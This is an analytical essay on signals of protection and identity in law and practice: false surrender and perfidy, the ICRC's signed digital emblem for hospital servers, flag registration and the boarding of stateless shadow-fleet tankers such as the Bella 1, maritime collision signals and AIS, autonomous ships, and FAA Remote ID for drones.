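A soldier commits perfidy if he raises his hands, waits for a patrol to leave cover and then shoots one of its members. If he runs away once they lower their rifles, he has abused their trust, but Article 37 does not apply because he has not killed, injured or captured anyone. It also does not apply to a soldier who surrenders sincerely and later changes his mind, because he did not intend a betrayal when he raised his hands. Both men still lose their protection under Article 41, the first when he tries to escape and the second as soon as he commits a hostile act.

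A fighter who dresses as a civilian to get close to a sentry and shoot him also commits perfidy. Using the same clothes to slip past the sentry and photograph a bridge is not perfidy, although the fighter risks losing his combatant status. A sniper in jeans who fires from a hidden window probably doesn't commit perfidy either, because nobody held fire because of his clothes. Critics have accused the Pentagon of perfidy for reportedly using an aircraft painted to look like a civilian plane in its first strike on an alleged drug-trafficking boat. That accusation depends partly on whether the people in the boat saw the aircraft and trusted its appearance, and on whether the law of war applied.

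Article 37 does not mention distress calls, so whether a false one is perfidy depends partly on what the caller wants the enemy to believe. Suppose a warship's crew radio that they are sinking, then torpedo the enemy vessel that comes to rescue them. This is perfidy because the law protects shipwrecked sailors who refrain from hostile acts, and the crew have used that protection to kill. If they send the same call only to draw the enemy away from a convoy, and nobody is harmed, Article 37 does not cover it. Article 38 might, since it separately bans the deliberate misuse of internationally recognised protective signals. But a radio operator who imitates an enemy platoon calling for help is using misinformation, a lawful ruse, because the soldiers who answer think they are helping comrades rather than sparing an enemy whom the law protects.

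Wearing an enemy uniform also sends a false signal, because a sentry takes the wearer for a comrade. In 1947 an American military court acquitted Otto Skorzeny, who had sent German soldiers into action in American uniforms, without giving its reasons. Article 39 of Additional Protocol I now bans wearing enemy uniforms during an attack, whether or not the deception counts as perfidy.

Article 38 also bans improper use of the red cross even when it causes no casualties. An army that paints a red cross on an ammunition truck breaks the rule even if the truck arrives without incident. Ships that sail under false flags and software that poses as a human visitor also exploit the trust of those who rely on the signal, but other rules cover them.

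### How a few fakes endanger everyone who surrenders

False surrenders make captors slower to believe genuine ones. In a simple model, a few false surrenders are enough to make a captor stop accepting any surrender.

Suppose a captor must either accept a surrender or shoot. Accepting a false surrender costs him L, which is mostly the danger to his own life. Refusing a genuine one costs him G, which includes the information a prisoner might have given and the risk of prosecution. If a share p of surrenders are genuine, accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, and refusing has an expected cost of pG. A purely self-interested captor therefore accepts only when

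p > L / (L + G).

If L is 9 and G is 1, the captor will accept surrenders only if more than 90% of them are genuine. The table shows captors' total losses under each policy when 100 people surrender.

| False surrenders out of 100 | Cost of accepting all | Cost of refusing all | Self-interested choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 95 | Accept |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | Either |
| 15 | 135 | 85 | Refuse |

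In the last row, 85 people who meant to surrender die because 15 others were pretending.

This model describes only incentives. The law forbids refusing a surrender, so a soldier who shot a man with raised hands could not defend himself by citing the proportion of surrenders that are fake.

Armies can still change the incentives. Prosecuting soldiers who shoot surrendering people raises G, and a safer way of taking prisoners lowers L. Tripling G, or cutting L to a third, would lower the threshold from 90% to 75%. Jasutis and colleagues recommend that captors keep their weapons pointed at surrendering people, tell them to disarm and then approach slowly, and finally restrain and search them. These steps protect the captors without requiring them to guess who is sincere.

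Once captors start refusing surrenders, the share that are genuine can also fall, because soldiers who expect the enemy to shoot them will stop surrendering, while those who only pretend to surrender were planning to fight anyway.

The captor's decision also depends on what share of surrenders he believes are false, and he may be wrong. On Guadalcanal in 1942, American troops went to meet Japanese soldiers they expected to surrender, partly because someone thought he had seen a white flag. More than twenty Americans died. The Japanese may never have offered to surrender, but some writers think the incident made Allied troops more willing to shoot Japanese soldiers who tried to surrender.

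### Sri Lanka, Iraq and Mosul

Jasutis and colleagues write that in February 2001 the Sri Lankan army was reporting many dead Tamil Tigers but very few prisoners. The army's chief said that the Tigers often hid armed fighters and suicide bombers among people surrendering. Most of his soldiers therefore wouldn't risk taking prisoners and shot Tigers on sight instead.

This is what the model predicts, but the chief was also excusing his own troops for an unlawful practice. An army that had never wanted prisoners could have given the same explanation. Historians have a similar dispute about the Kilmichael ambush in Ireland in 1920. The rebel commander, Tom Barry, said that a false surrender had led him to disbelieve later ones, but some historians think he invented the story to justify killing the whole enemy unit.

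In Iraq in 2003, US Marines died in at least two ambushes in which Iraqis, some in civilian clothes, pretended to surrender and then opened fire as the Marines approached. American soldiers became more cautious and much more likely to shoot Iraqis who did not behave correctly while surrendering. They still took prisoners, so the Iraqis most at risk were probably those who were frightened, confused or unable to understand instructions. Jasutis and colleagues take both this account and the Sri Lankan one from a Heritage Foundation commentary dated 26 March 2003, about a week into the invasion. That was too early to tell whether the change in behaviour lasted.

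In Mosul in 2017, fighters from the Islamic State group feigned surrender to Iraqi forces in order to carry out a mass suicide attack. The Iraqis demanded that they come out in small groups, and the fighters refused. Jasutis and colleagues conclude from this refusal that the surrender was not unconditional.

Requiring fighters to surrender in small groups was a good test of sincerity. Someone who really wants to surrender loses little by complying, but the requirement spoils a plan to kill as many soldiers as possible at once. It also puts fewer captors within reach of any one bomb. The test isn't perfect, because sincere fighters may fear what will happen to them once they are separated, but it is much better than refusing all surrenders.

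### From painted crosses to signed emblems

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal serve as evidence of legal protection, which a hospital has even without them. A fake red cross therefore doesn't change a real hospital's rights, but it gives attackers a reason to doubt the real hospital's emblem. There are also protective signs for cultural property (the blue shield), civil defence, and installations containing dangerous forces, such as dams.

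Aid organisations often mark their hospitals with their own logos instead. *Digital Emblems*, a draft on electronic versions of protective signs (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), notes that customary law protects these hospitals equally, as long as an attacker can reasonably understand what the logo means.

D'Cunha and Vignati explain that the red cross had to be simple enough for people to reproduce quickly in wartime. That also makes it easy to fake with red paint. An observer who doubts a cross on a roof can watch whether ambulances or ammunition trucks use the building. But someone attacking a computer network from another country may see only a server's address, which doesn't show whether the server holds patient records or military orders.

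Humanitarian organisations already suffer serious intrusions. A 2022 attack on the ICRC's servers exposed the personal data of more than 515,000 people, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026). According to D'Cunha and Vignati, a warring party that deletes or encrypts patient records, or interferes with medical equipment, violates the law of war. States disagree about whether data is an "object" that the law protects from attack, and whether merely stopping a system from working counts as an attack. These disputes matter less for hospitals, because the duty to respect and protect them also forbids interfering with their work.

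The ICRC has been developing a digital emblem since 2020. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* describes nearly four years of consultations, after which the organization chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM). Like the painted cross, the digital emblem would create no new legal protection.

### How the digital emblem works

The emblem is a short file with a digital signature, not a picture. An organisation signs the file with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out the design in detail. For a hospital, it would work like this:

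1. The hospital chooses a network service to mark, identified by its domain name or internet address. It must use that service only for protected purposes, so it cannot mark a server that it shares with the army.
2. An authority, such as a state, signs an endorsement, which works like a certificate. The endorsement confirms that a public key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. It can also limit which addresses the hospital marks and how long each emblem lasts.
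3. The hospital signs the emblem, which lists the marked addresses and gives a start date and an expiry date.
4. The hospital publishes the emblem and its endorsements. Linker (2026), in *ADEM over DNS*, proposes doing this in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to find the internet address behind a name.
5. Before attacking a server, a military unit looks up its emblem. The unit's software checks the signatures and expiry dates, and whether the emblem stays within the limits of each endorsement.

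An army cannot copy a hospital's emblem onto its own server the way it could copy a painted cross, because the emblem lists the addresses it covers.

A valid signature proves little if nobody knows whose key made it, so the software also grades the result. An emblem gets a low grade if it is signed with an unknown key, a better one if the key is linked to the organisation's website, and the best if another organisation has endorsed it. Within each grade, the result also depends on whether the checker already trusts one of the keys. Linker strongly advises against relying on an unknown key without confirming it in some other way.

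The checker decides which authorities to trust, and an army might trust only its own government and its allies. But a hospital usually needs protection from its own government's enemies, who have the least reason to believe that government's endorsement. A hospital can collect several endorsements, so one from a neutral state or a respected aid organisation might help.

D'Cunha and Vignati want no central body to control the digital emblem, just as none controls the painted one. The Fainchtein draft would let any party to an armed conflict, not only states, authorise emblems. This could help hospitals in rebel territory, which have often gone without the red cross because national law puts the defence ministry in charge of it. The government's forces would still have to trust an endorsement from the rebels. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique*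 (2026) reports that it is still undecided who could certify humanitarian organisations.

### Checking without giving oneself away

Armies will not look up digital emblems if doing so reveals their plans. An attacker has to check every possible target, including the military ones. If these checks were detectable, an army could watch its own servers for emblem lookups and learn which ones the enemy was about to attack. D'Cunha and Vignati point out that nobody alerts a hospital by looking at the cross on its roof, and they want the digital emblem to work the same way.

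Publishing emblems through DNS could help an attacker check for one without alerting the target. The attacker can send the lookup through a large public DNS service, so that the target's own DNS server receives the request from that service rather than from the attacker. Fainchtein and colleagues allow some parties to detect a check, provided the checker can hide among enough other users. They require each design to specify who could detect a check and under what conditions.

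Secret checking makes violations harder to prove. If lookups are undetectable, the hospital has no record to help a prosecutor show that the attacker looked up the emblem and attacked anyway. The hospital could still try to prove that a valid emblem was available at the time. That might be enough, because according to Fainchtein and colleagues, armed forces have a duty to check whether their targets bear an emblem. A commander who never checked would be in much the same position as a soldier who fires without looking for raised hands.

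Other uses of the technology may need a record that the emblem was checked. For example, customs officers are not allowed to open a diplomatic pouch, but they may want to show afterwards that they verified its digital emblem.

### Taking an emblem down

A hospital may decide that its emblem is attracting attackers and remove it, as some armies have done with the painted cross. In the June 2026 version of the draft, an emblem counted as removed if a check no longer found it. An expired emblem did not count, since an attacker could still find it. The July revision by Fainchtein and colleagues has a stricter requirement that nobody should be able to establish, after the removal, that the hospital ever had an emblem.

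A signed emblem seems unlikely to fully meet this standard. An attacker who saved a copy before the hospital removed it would still have a list of servers signed by the hospital, and the list would be convincing because the signature is hard to forge. Linker's design also has organisations commit to their main keys in public logs, so that they cannot later deny having used them. The logs would not show which servers a hospital had marked, but they could show that it had taken part in the scheme. The July draft leaves some room for such compromises by letting each design specify when it is acceptable for someone to discover a past emblem.

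Removing every trace of an emblem would also destroy useful evidence, because a hospital could not then easily prove that its emblem was in place on the day of an attack.

### Where the project stands

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open standards body for the internet, has a working group on digital emblems that began work in July 2025. According to the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem) Internet Drafts*, the group must first settle the requirements, then an architecture, and then a protocol for finding and checking emblems through DNS. It had planned a last call for comments on the requirements for November 2025.

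The requirements for digital emblems were still a draft in June 2026 and were revised again on 6 July. An IETF agenda for a meeting in Vienna set aside twenty minutes for issues from the last call. IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* listed the requirements draft as the group's only adopted document that month. The group has not adopted Linker's specification, which is an individual proposal. The emblem therefore had no agreed technical standard, and the group had only begun to consider the architecture.

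The ICRC launched the second phase of the project in Geneva on 9 July 2026. Swissinfo reports that several national Red Cross societies have tried the prototype, which the ICRC developed with ETH Zurich. Testing and refining it will take several more years, and nobody yet knows what it will cost. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace*, a statement of support for the project, says testers still have to examine how organisations would deploy the emblem in real-world conditions and how others would discover, authenticate and verify it there.

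Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, says the law of war will also have to define the emblem. Swissinfo explains that states could amend the annex to Additional Protocol I, which already defines the flashing blue light for medical aircraft, or negotiate a fourth additional protocol, which would take longer. An amended annex would not bind the United States because it never ratified Protocol I.

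### Does the emblem point to soft targets?

Hospitals often have weak computer security and cannot tolerate long interruptions, so a list of marked servers could help an attacker. Fainchtein and colleagues concede that an emblem can increase the risk of a targeted attack, so they want hospitals to be able to remove it.

Gisel replies that visibility can improve protection. He says that when states adopted the red cross in 1864, some people might have feared that marked ambulances would attract more fire, but "the opposite proved true". He adds that the ICRC consulted states and security experts before concluding that a digital emblem would be effective.

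The comparison with 1864 is not very reassuring, because a soldier then could fire only at ambulances within range, whereas an attacker with ordinary software could look up emblems on thousands of servers from another continent. More recently, medical units in Afghanistan went without the emblem after the Taliban attacked their vehicles and staff. However, attackers can already find most hospitals through their public websites, so the emblem would reveal most about less obvious machines, such as a server with an uninformative name that stores X-ray images.

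The emblem's effect probably depends on the attacker. Stéphane Duguin, who runs the Geneva foundation Protect.ngo, told Swissinfo that humanitarian organisations face both criminals who extort ransoms indiscriminately and states that target organisations whose work they oppose. The criminals may ignore the emblem or use it to find victims. A state that wants to disrupt a particular aid organisation already knows whom it is attacking. The emblem should help most with a military force that wants to avoid hospitals but cannot tell which servers belong to them. Microsoft mentions misidentification and spillover as risks, and argues that machine-readable signals matter more as cyber operations become more automated. Attack software could check every address for the emblem before acting, if its makers built in that step.

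Duguin calls the emblem a good solution for reducing targeted attacks in conflicts, provided that organisations also use other defences. But he warns that some may lack the money or expertise to adopt it. If armies came to expect emblems, they might treat an unmarked hospital server as a lawful target, even though the law would protect it equally. Nobody has tested the emblem's effect on attackers in a war, so there is no evidence yet on whether it would prevent more attacks than it caused.

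### Will armies forge it?

A digital signature makes an emblem much harder to forge, but someone who stole a hospital's secret key could sign emblems with it. Fainchtein and colleagues therefore require any authorisation system to include a way to deal with stolen keys, for example by cancelling them or by using credentials that expire quickly.

A government could also falsely endorse a military server as a hospital. The signatures would all be valid, so the software could not detect the lie. Linker's public logs would help investigators trace the keys to the organisations that used them, but only after someone had discovered that the server was military.

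Gisel answers that once states write the digital emblem into the law of war, they will have the same duty to suppress its misuse, including its use to shield military systems, as they have with the red cross. This is an advantage of changing the law. Article 37 would seldom apply, because an army that hides a server behind a false emblem might not kill, injure or capture anyone by doing so. Article 38 does not require any of these outcomes, but it covers only emblems that the treaties provide for and other internationally recognised protective signs, and it is not yet clear that the digital emblem is either.

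Even with legal recognition, each state would still police its own armed forces, which are the ones that would gain from a false emblem. If an army used valid emblems to hide military servers, its enemies would have reason to distrust that country's genuine hospital emblems too.

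## Flags, registration and tracking of ships and drones

A hospital's digital emblem would depend on a state or another authority to vouch for it, and ships have long depended on states in the same way. A ship gets its nationality by being entered in a state's register, and Article 91 of the Law of the Sea Convention requires that state to issue documents confirming the ship's right to fly its flag.

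Under Article 92, the flag state normally has exclusive jurisdiction over its ships on the high seas. A foreign navy may not stop such a ship, search it or arrest its crew there, even if the cargo breaks the foreign country's laws. The protection is weaker near land, where a coastal state can enforce some of its laws in its territorial sea, which reaches up to twelve nautical miles from the coast. It must still let foreign ships pass if they do not threaten its peace, good order or security.

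The flag state can also let a foreign navy board a ship. Jennifer Parker, writing for the Lowy Institute (2026), an Australian think tank, describes how American forces intercepted the tanker Centuries on 20 December 2025 with the authorisation of Panama, its flag state. Panama offers a flag of convenience, meaning that it registers ships with which it has little real connection. In Parker's experience, such states commonly consent when another navy asks, so a shipowner who chooses a flag for its light scrutiny may get little protection from the state.

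Article 91 requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has held that other states cannot refuse to recognise a registration because the link looks weak (M/V Saiga (No. 2) and Virginia G). A warship's captain who knows that a flag state has never inspected a tanker must still respect the tanker's flag.

A ship can lack a nationality for several reasons. Its flag state may strike it off the register, as Panama did with the M Sophia. Its crew may claim a flag that no state granted. It may also forfeit every flag under Article 92 by switching between them for convenience. The first two happened with the tanker Jin Hui. *'Statelessness' and Maritime Law Enforcement in International Law* (2026), from the National Maritime Foundation, an Indian think tank, recounts that Panama removed the ship from its register after the European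 Union sanctioned it. The ship then broadcast that it was Syrian, but Syria notified the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, that it had not registered the ship. Sweden detained the tanker in May 2026.

### What a navy may do to a stateless ship

When a warship's officers board a ship under Article 110 because they suspect it is stateless, they must first check its right to fly its flag. They may examine the ship further only if they still suspect it after seeing its documents. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation for any loss.

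This allocates the risk of a mistake differently from the law on surrender. A captain may act on a reasonable suspicion that turns out to be wrong because his government can pay for a day's delay to a tanker, whereas no payment can undo the shooting of someone who was trying to surrender.

In practice, a ship's master may have to prove the ship's nationality once a navy suspects that it has none. France boarded the tanker Boracay after the crew failed to produce evidence of the Benin flag they claimed, and a French court later convicted the captain in his absence for refusing to comply with orders. The National Maritime Foundation describes the case as a reversal of the burden of proof.

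Article 110 does not specify what a state may do once it has confirmed that a ship is stateless. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes two theories. Under the "Any State Theory", any state may enforce its law against the ship. Under the "Nexus State Theory", a state needs some connection with the ship, such as the nationality of its crew or ultimate owners.

The United States and Britain take the first view. According to the US Navy's legal handbook, stateless ships are subject to the jurisdiction of all nations because they have no nation's protection. Article 90 can be used to support this view. It gives the right to sail ships on the high seas to states, so seizing a stateless ship does not infringe any state's right. McLaughlin also identifies a worry about impunity. If a navy could only inspect a stateless tanker and then had to let it go, shipowners might prefer to have no flag.

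Supporters of the second view can point out that the Convention expressly allows any state to seize a pirate ship and arrest the people on board, but has no such provision for stateless ships. Deligiannis Virvos, De Lucia and Solski note in *Interceptions in the high seas* (2026) that a strict reading allows only boarding and inspection, and that many scholars require a connection before a state may seize the ship. The crew and owners also have their own nationalities, so their home states could often prosecute them.

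The narrower view fits the text better, but governments are moving towards the broader one. Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues find no consistent practice yet, although they see the European Union starting to act as the United States and Britain do.

Even a government that takes the broad view needs a domestic court that can hear the case. The United States seized the tanker Skipper in the Caribbean in late 2025, when it was falsely claiming Guyana's flag, and asked a court in Washington to declare the ship forfeit. The judge dismissed the case on 4 December 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Court Dismisses US Forfeiture Claim for Oil Tanker Seized off Venezuela* (2026). The government had relied partly on a law that sends cases about property in a foreign country to the Washington court, and the judge held that the high seas are not a foreign country. The government can appeal.

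### The Bella 1

The tanker Bella 1 belonged to the "shadow fleet", a loose group of ships that carry oil in breach of sanctions and often conceal their identities. The ship took about 1.8 million barrels of Iranian oil to Asia in the autumn of 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's June 2026 press release *Master of Shadow Fleet Tanker Pleads Guilty in D.C.* The captain, Avtandil Kalandadze, sailed with the tracking transmitter off and concealed the ship's name while transferring the oil to another vessel.

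On 20 December 2025 the US Coast Guard tried to board the Bella 1 in the Caribbean as it sailed to Venezuela. Kalandadze claimed that the ship was Guyanese, which Guyana denied. He ignored orders to stop and fled into the Atlantic, and a Coast Guard cutter followed.

During the chase the crew painted a Russian flag on the hull, and the ship appeared in Russia's register under a new name, Marinera. Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues date the painting to 30 December and the registration to 1 January at the latest, but *US Boarding Russian-Flagged Oil Tanker Breaks Precedent* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, puts the registration potentially as early as 24 December. On 31 December Russia asked the United States to stop the pursuit. American forces, with British help, seized the ship on 7 January 2026, about 190 miles south of Iceland.

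Both governments called the ship stateless. According to Lloyd's List, Russia protested that no state may use force against ships duly registered in another country.

### Whether the Russian flag counted

Article 92 forbids a ship to change its flag during a voyage unless there is "a real transfer of ownership or change of registry". Parker thinks the drafters had this sort of manoeuvre in mind. She concludes that the boarding was probably lawful because Russia had not lawfully registered the ship, but she calls it an open question whether an online registration had taken effect by then.

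Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues answer that a change of registry is one of the exceptions, and that the Russian database listed the ship before its seizure. Under the Tribunal's rulings, other states could not dismiss the registration as a mere convenience. They also consider it irrelevant that the ship had been stateless in December, because the test is whether the Americans had reasonable grounds to think it stateless when they boarded. McLaughlin likewise finds the seizure hard to justify on the public evidence, though he says the United States may know something that undermines Russia's claim.

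RUSI adds that states have changed ships' flags at sea before. In July 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a Kuwaiti tanker raised the American flag in the Gulf of Oman so that the US Navy could protect it. More than forty shadow-fleet tankers joined the Russian register between June 2025 and early January 2026, and few were in their new home port when they registered.

The American and British side has several arguments:

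- **The change was incomplete.** By Addleshaw Goddard's account, the two governments found no clear removal from the previous register and no full entry in the Russian one. The first half of this is weak, because they also said that the Guyanese flag was false, in which case there was no registration to remove.
- **There was no registry to change.** Read literally, a "change of registry" requires an earlier registry. But if the ship had no flag, it also did not "change" its flag, so Article 92 may not have prohibited what it did.
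- **A ship cannot register while fleeing.** RUSI takes this to be the crux of the British case. It has obvious practical appeal, because a right to board stateless ships is worth little if they can acquire a flag during the chase. However, the Convention contains no such rule, and RUSI calls the point seemingly untested.
- **The ship used two flags for convenience.** McLaughlin doubts this argument because he has seen no claim that two states had registered the ship at the time of the seizure. The National Maritime Foundation thinks a ship need not be validly registered in both states, which would help the Americans, since the crew claimed Guyana's flag and then Russia's within a fortnight.

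The exception for a transfer of ownership may matter too. A Russian company, Burevestmarin, later told an American court that it had bought the ship on 17 December, three days before the Coast Guard first tried to board. If the sale was real, the new flag followed a change of owner and was more than an attempt to escape. The United States does not recognise the sale and lists a Turkish company as the owner.

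The Russian registration was probably valid, on the public evidence. The best argument against it is that the ship was registered while it was being pursued, and states could reasonably adopt a new rule against that. A soldier can validly surrender at the last moment, because the protection exists for that moment. But a ship's nationality is supposed to mean that a state supervises the ship and takes responsibility for it, and an online register entry made during a chase is poor evidence of that.

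No court has decided the point. American prosecutors charged Kalandadze with falsely claiming the Guyanese flag to prevent the seizure, and with failing to stop. A summary by the law firm Chalos & Co, *U.S. DOJ Criminally Charges Captain of M/T Bella 1* (2026), explains that the second charge depended on the ship having been stateless. He pleaded guilty to that charge, so no trial tested it, and in August he was sentenced to ten months in prison (Schuler, 2026, *Shadow Fleet Tanker Captain Sentenced to 10 Months*). The government sold the ship for $9.1 million. The Maritime Executive's *Russian Owner of Notorious Tanker Challenge US Sale as It Reaches Scrappers* (2026) reports that it reached Bangladesh for scrapping on 4 November, while Burevestmarin was still contesting the sale.

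### The Smyrtos

The Smyrtos was a much simpler case. Lloyd's List reports that Cameroon removed the tanker and 35 other shadow-fleet ships from its register in June 2026, after diplomatic pressure from the European Union. British marines boarded the Smyrtos in the English Channel on 14 June, while it was carrying Russian oil to India. It had made similar voyages through the Channel before. The British government relied on the right to verify a ship's nationality, according to gCaptain's *UK Boards Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker in First Direct Interdiction Operation*.

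| Ship | Flag its crew claimed | What the register showed | Basis for boarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries | Panama | Valid registration | Panama's consent |
| M Sophia | Panama | Panama had cancelled it | No nationality |
| Smyrtos | None known after Cameroon | Cameroon had cancelled it | No nationality |
| Bella 1 | Guyana, then Russia | Guyana denied it, Russia confirmed it | No nationality, which Russia disputes |

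A decision in an office in Cameroon was enough to remove the Smyrtos's protection, without any change in the ship's conduct at sea. Registries therefore have a good deal of power over ships, and shipowners have a reason to find one that will resist foreign pressure. McGill International Review's *Why Russia's Shadow Fleet Is Harder To Stop Than It Looks* cites a Ukrainian intelligence claim that Russia is preparing to put eighty more tankers under its own flag. Britain could not then board those tankers on the ground it used for the Smyrtos, but Russia would have to answer for ships whose connection with it had been easier to deny.

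Boarding the ship has also proved easier than deciding what to do with it. In *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil*, Schuler (2026) reported that it was still anchored off southern England on 3 December, with more than 113,000 tonnes of crude aboard and no timetable for moving it.

### Signals of intent and incapacity

A flag shows which state answers for a ship, but the crew of an approaching vessel need to know where the ship is about to go. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, a 1972 treaty, provide signals for this. When two ships can see each other and one with an engine manoeuvres as the rules allow or require, it must sound its whistle:

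- One short blast means that it is turning to starboard, which is to the right.
- Two short blasts mean that it is turning to port.
- Three short blasts mean that its engines are running astern.

These signals announce something the ship is already doing. On American inland waters, however, a ship meeting another sounds one short blast to propose passing on the other's port side, and the other ship sounds the same signal if it agrees. The international rules have a similar exchange for overtaking in a narrow channel when the ship ahead has to make room.

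A crew that does not understand what another ship is doing, or doubts that it is doing enough to avoid a collision, must sound at least five short, rapid blasts. The Supreme Court declined to impose a similar duty to signal doubt on police who hear an unclear request for a lawyer. Signalling doubt takes a ship's crew almost no effort, and a wrong guess could sink both ships.

The rules also cover a vessel "not under command", meaning one that cannot manoeuvre, for example because its engine or steering has failed. It shows two red lights, one above the other and visible from all directions, or two black balls by day. Ships under power and sailing vessels must then keep out of its way, and fishing vessels must do so as far as possible. The lights are an evidentiary signal, because the ship's status comes from its inability to manoeuvre. A captain who shows them while drifting by choice is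 not entitled to the same treatment.

The other crew can give way only if they know about the breakdown. The rule on keeping clear applies when ships are in sight of one another. In fog, the disabled ship sounds one long blast and two short ones at least every two minutes, but ships that are fishing or towing use the same signal, so a listener learns only that something limits the ship's movements. Every ship must therefore go at a speed suited to the fog, whatever signals its crew hears. Even in clear weather, a crew with priority must do what it can to help avoid a collision if the ship that should give way has come too close to prevent one alone.

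### Automatic identification and its successor

Most large ships also carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) radio transmitter, which broadcasts the ship's name, identity number, position, course and speed. The crew can add the destination and a status such as "not under command", so a single message can convey identity, status and intent. The first three digits of the identity number normally indicate the flag state, so the Jin Hui could identify itself as Syrian without raising a flag.

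AIS was meant to help ships avoid each other. Its messages carry no digital signature, so receivers have no built-in way to tell if a crew has entered another ship's number or transmitted a false position. A crew can also turn the transmitter off. The IMO counts this as one sign of a shadow fleet ship, unless the crew has a legitimate safety or security reason, as it may in waters with pirates.

The National Maritime Foundation argues that broadcasting a false nationality can amount to sailing under a second flag. On this argument, a tanker registered in the Cook Islands that transmits a Nicaraguan identification number could lose even the protection of its real registration. That would be a strong deterrent, but before acting, a navy would have to rule out a typing error or interference by someone else, since anyone with suitable equipment can transmit a false message in a ship's name.

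The IMO has approved a successor to AIS, the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), which ships may use instead. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the expected date for the new rules to take effect. VDES carries more data and adds authentication, which should make it harder to impersonate another ship. But a transmitter with a valid key can still send a false destination, or a false position if someone feeds it one, and the crew can still switch it off. Receivers will also continue to pick up unsigned messages as long as some ships keep AIS.

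Governments can compare these broadcasts with the position reports that ships regularly send them through a separate system, Long-Range Identification and Tracking. A mismatch would at least justify a closer look at the ship. Under amendments that the IMO was due to consider in December 2026, coastal states would receive standard reports free of charge.

### Ships without crews

The IMO's voluntary code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships that people control remotely or that can operate without human intervention. The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would come into force in January 2032.

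Under the code, a human master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even when he is not on board. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in the draft she examined, which defines autonomous ships by their ability to work without human help yet requires human oversight and control. This requirement may limit the ships' autonomy, but it leaves a person accountable for a wrong or missing signal.

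The IMO's non-mandatory safety code for autonomous ships incorporates the collision regulations, which require a proper look-out by sight and hearing. But The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports, based on a February draft, that the code does not yet specifically require navigation systems to interpret sound signals or radio calls, which most systems cannot do.

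That is a serious gap, because an autonomous ship can sound its own whistle correctly and still be unable to hear other ships' signals. If a ferry's crew sound five blasts because they doubt what an approaching cargo ship is doing, they will expect someone on its bridge to hear and react. A cargo ship that cannot hear the blasts may still avoid the ferry by radar and cameras, but it will miss the warning that its own movements are confusing. Microphones and software to classify a few standard blasts seem a modest thing to require before the code becomes binding.

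### Whether an uncrewed ship can be a warship

The code does not apply to warships, which Article 29 of the Convention defines by four conditions:

1. The ship belongs to a state's armed forces.
2. It bears external marks that show its nationality as a warship.
3. An officer commissioned by the government commands it, and his name appears in the official service list.
4. A crew under regular armed forces discipline mans it.

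An uncrewed ship can easily meet the first two. An officer ashore can probably meet the third, since the Article does not require the commander to be on board. The fourth is harder to meet because "manned by a crew", read literally, excludes a ship with nobody on it. The alternative is to count the sailors who operate it from land as its crew.

The definition's history supports the more flexible reading. The definition comes from a 1907 treaty on converting merchant ships into warships, which aimed to ensure that a state controlled and was responsible for any ship that fought on its behalf. Sailors at a remote station are as much under military discipline as sailors on deck. The argument is weaker for a ship that chooses its own course and targets for weeks, because its "crew" might be people who only receive its reports.

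Warship status matters because Article 110 gives the right to visit suspect merchant ships mainly to warships, and the law of naval warfare allows only warships to attack or capture enemy vessels. An uncrewed ship would also have difficulty carrying out a visit, since Article 110 provides for an officer to cross by boat and check the papers.

Immunity from seizure depends less on the definition of a warship, because other government ships on non-commercial service have it too. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea. The Pentagon called the drone a "sovereign immune vessel" and pointed out that it was marked as American property. China returned it within days, but that did not settle whether the drone was legally immune. The markings made it harder for China to say it had not known whose drone it was.

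### Remote ID for drones

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires small drones to identify themselves in flight through a system called Remote ID. The rule covers drones that people must register, including recreational drones weighing more than 250 grams and nearly all drones used for business. An owner can comply by flying a drone with built-in equipment, attaching a broadcast module, or staying within an area that the FAA has approved for drones without Remote ID.

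A drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts the following by radio from take-off until it shuts down:

- its serial number or a temporary session number
- its position, altitude and velocity
- the position and elevation of the control station, which is usually where the pilot is standing
- the time
- whether it is in an emergency

A drone with an add-on module broadcasts the module's serial number, gives the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position, and does not report emergencies.

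Anyone nearby can receive these messages, often with an ordinary smartphone, but they do not contain the owner's name. The FAA holds the registration records that link serial numbers to owners and shares them with authorised law enforcement and security agencies. A neighbour can therefore report a drone without learning who owns it. Registers of AI agents could be set up the same way.

The arrangement does not fully protect pilots, because an angry neighbour can find a pilot without knowing her name if his phone shows where she is standing. A drone retailer and its owner, Tyler Brennan, challenged the rule as an unreasonable search, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2022. The court reasoned that people who fly drones in open airspace generally cannot expect their location during the flight to be private.

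Remote ID also has weaknesses similar to those of AIS. The FAA requires tamper-resistant equipment but does not require each message to be digitally signed, so someone with a suitable transmitter can broadcast messages for a drone that does not exist. The pilots the police most want to find also have the most reason to fly without Remote ID.

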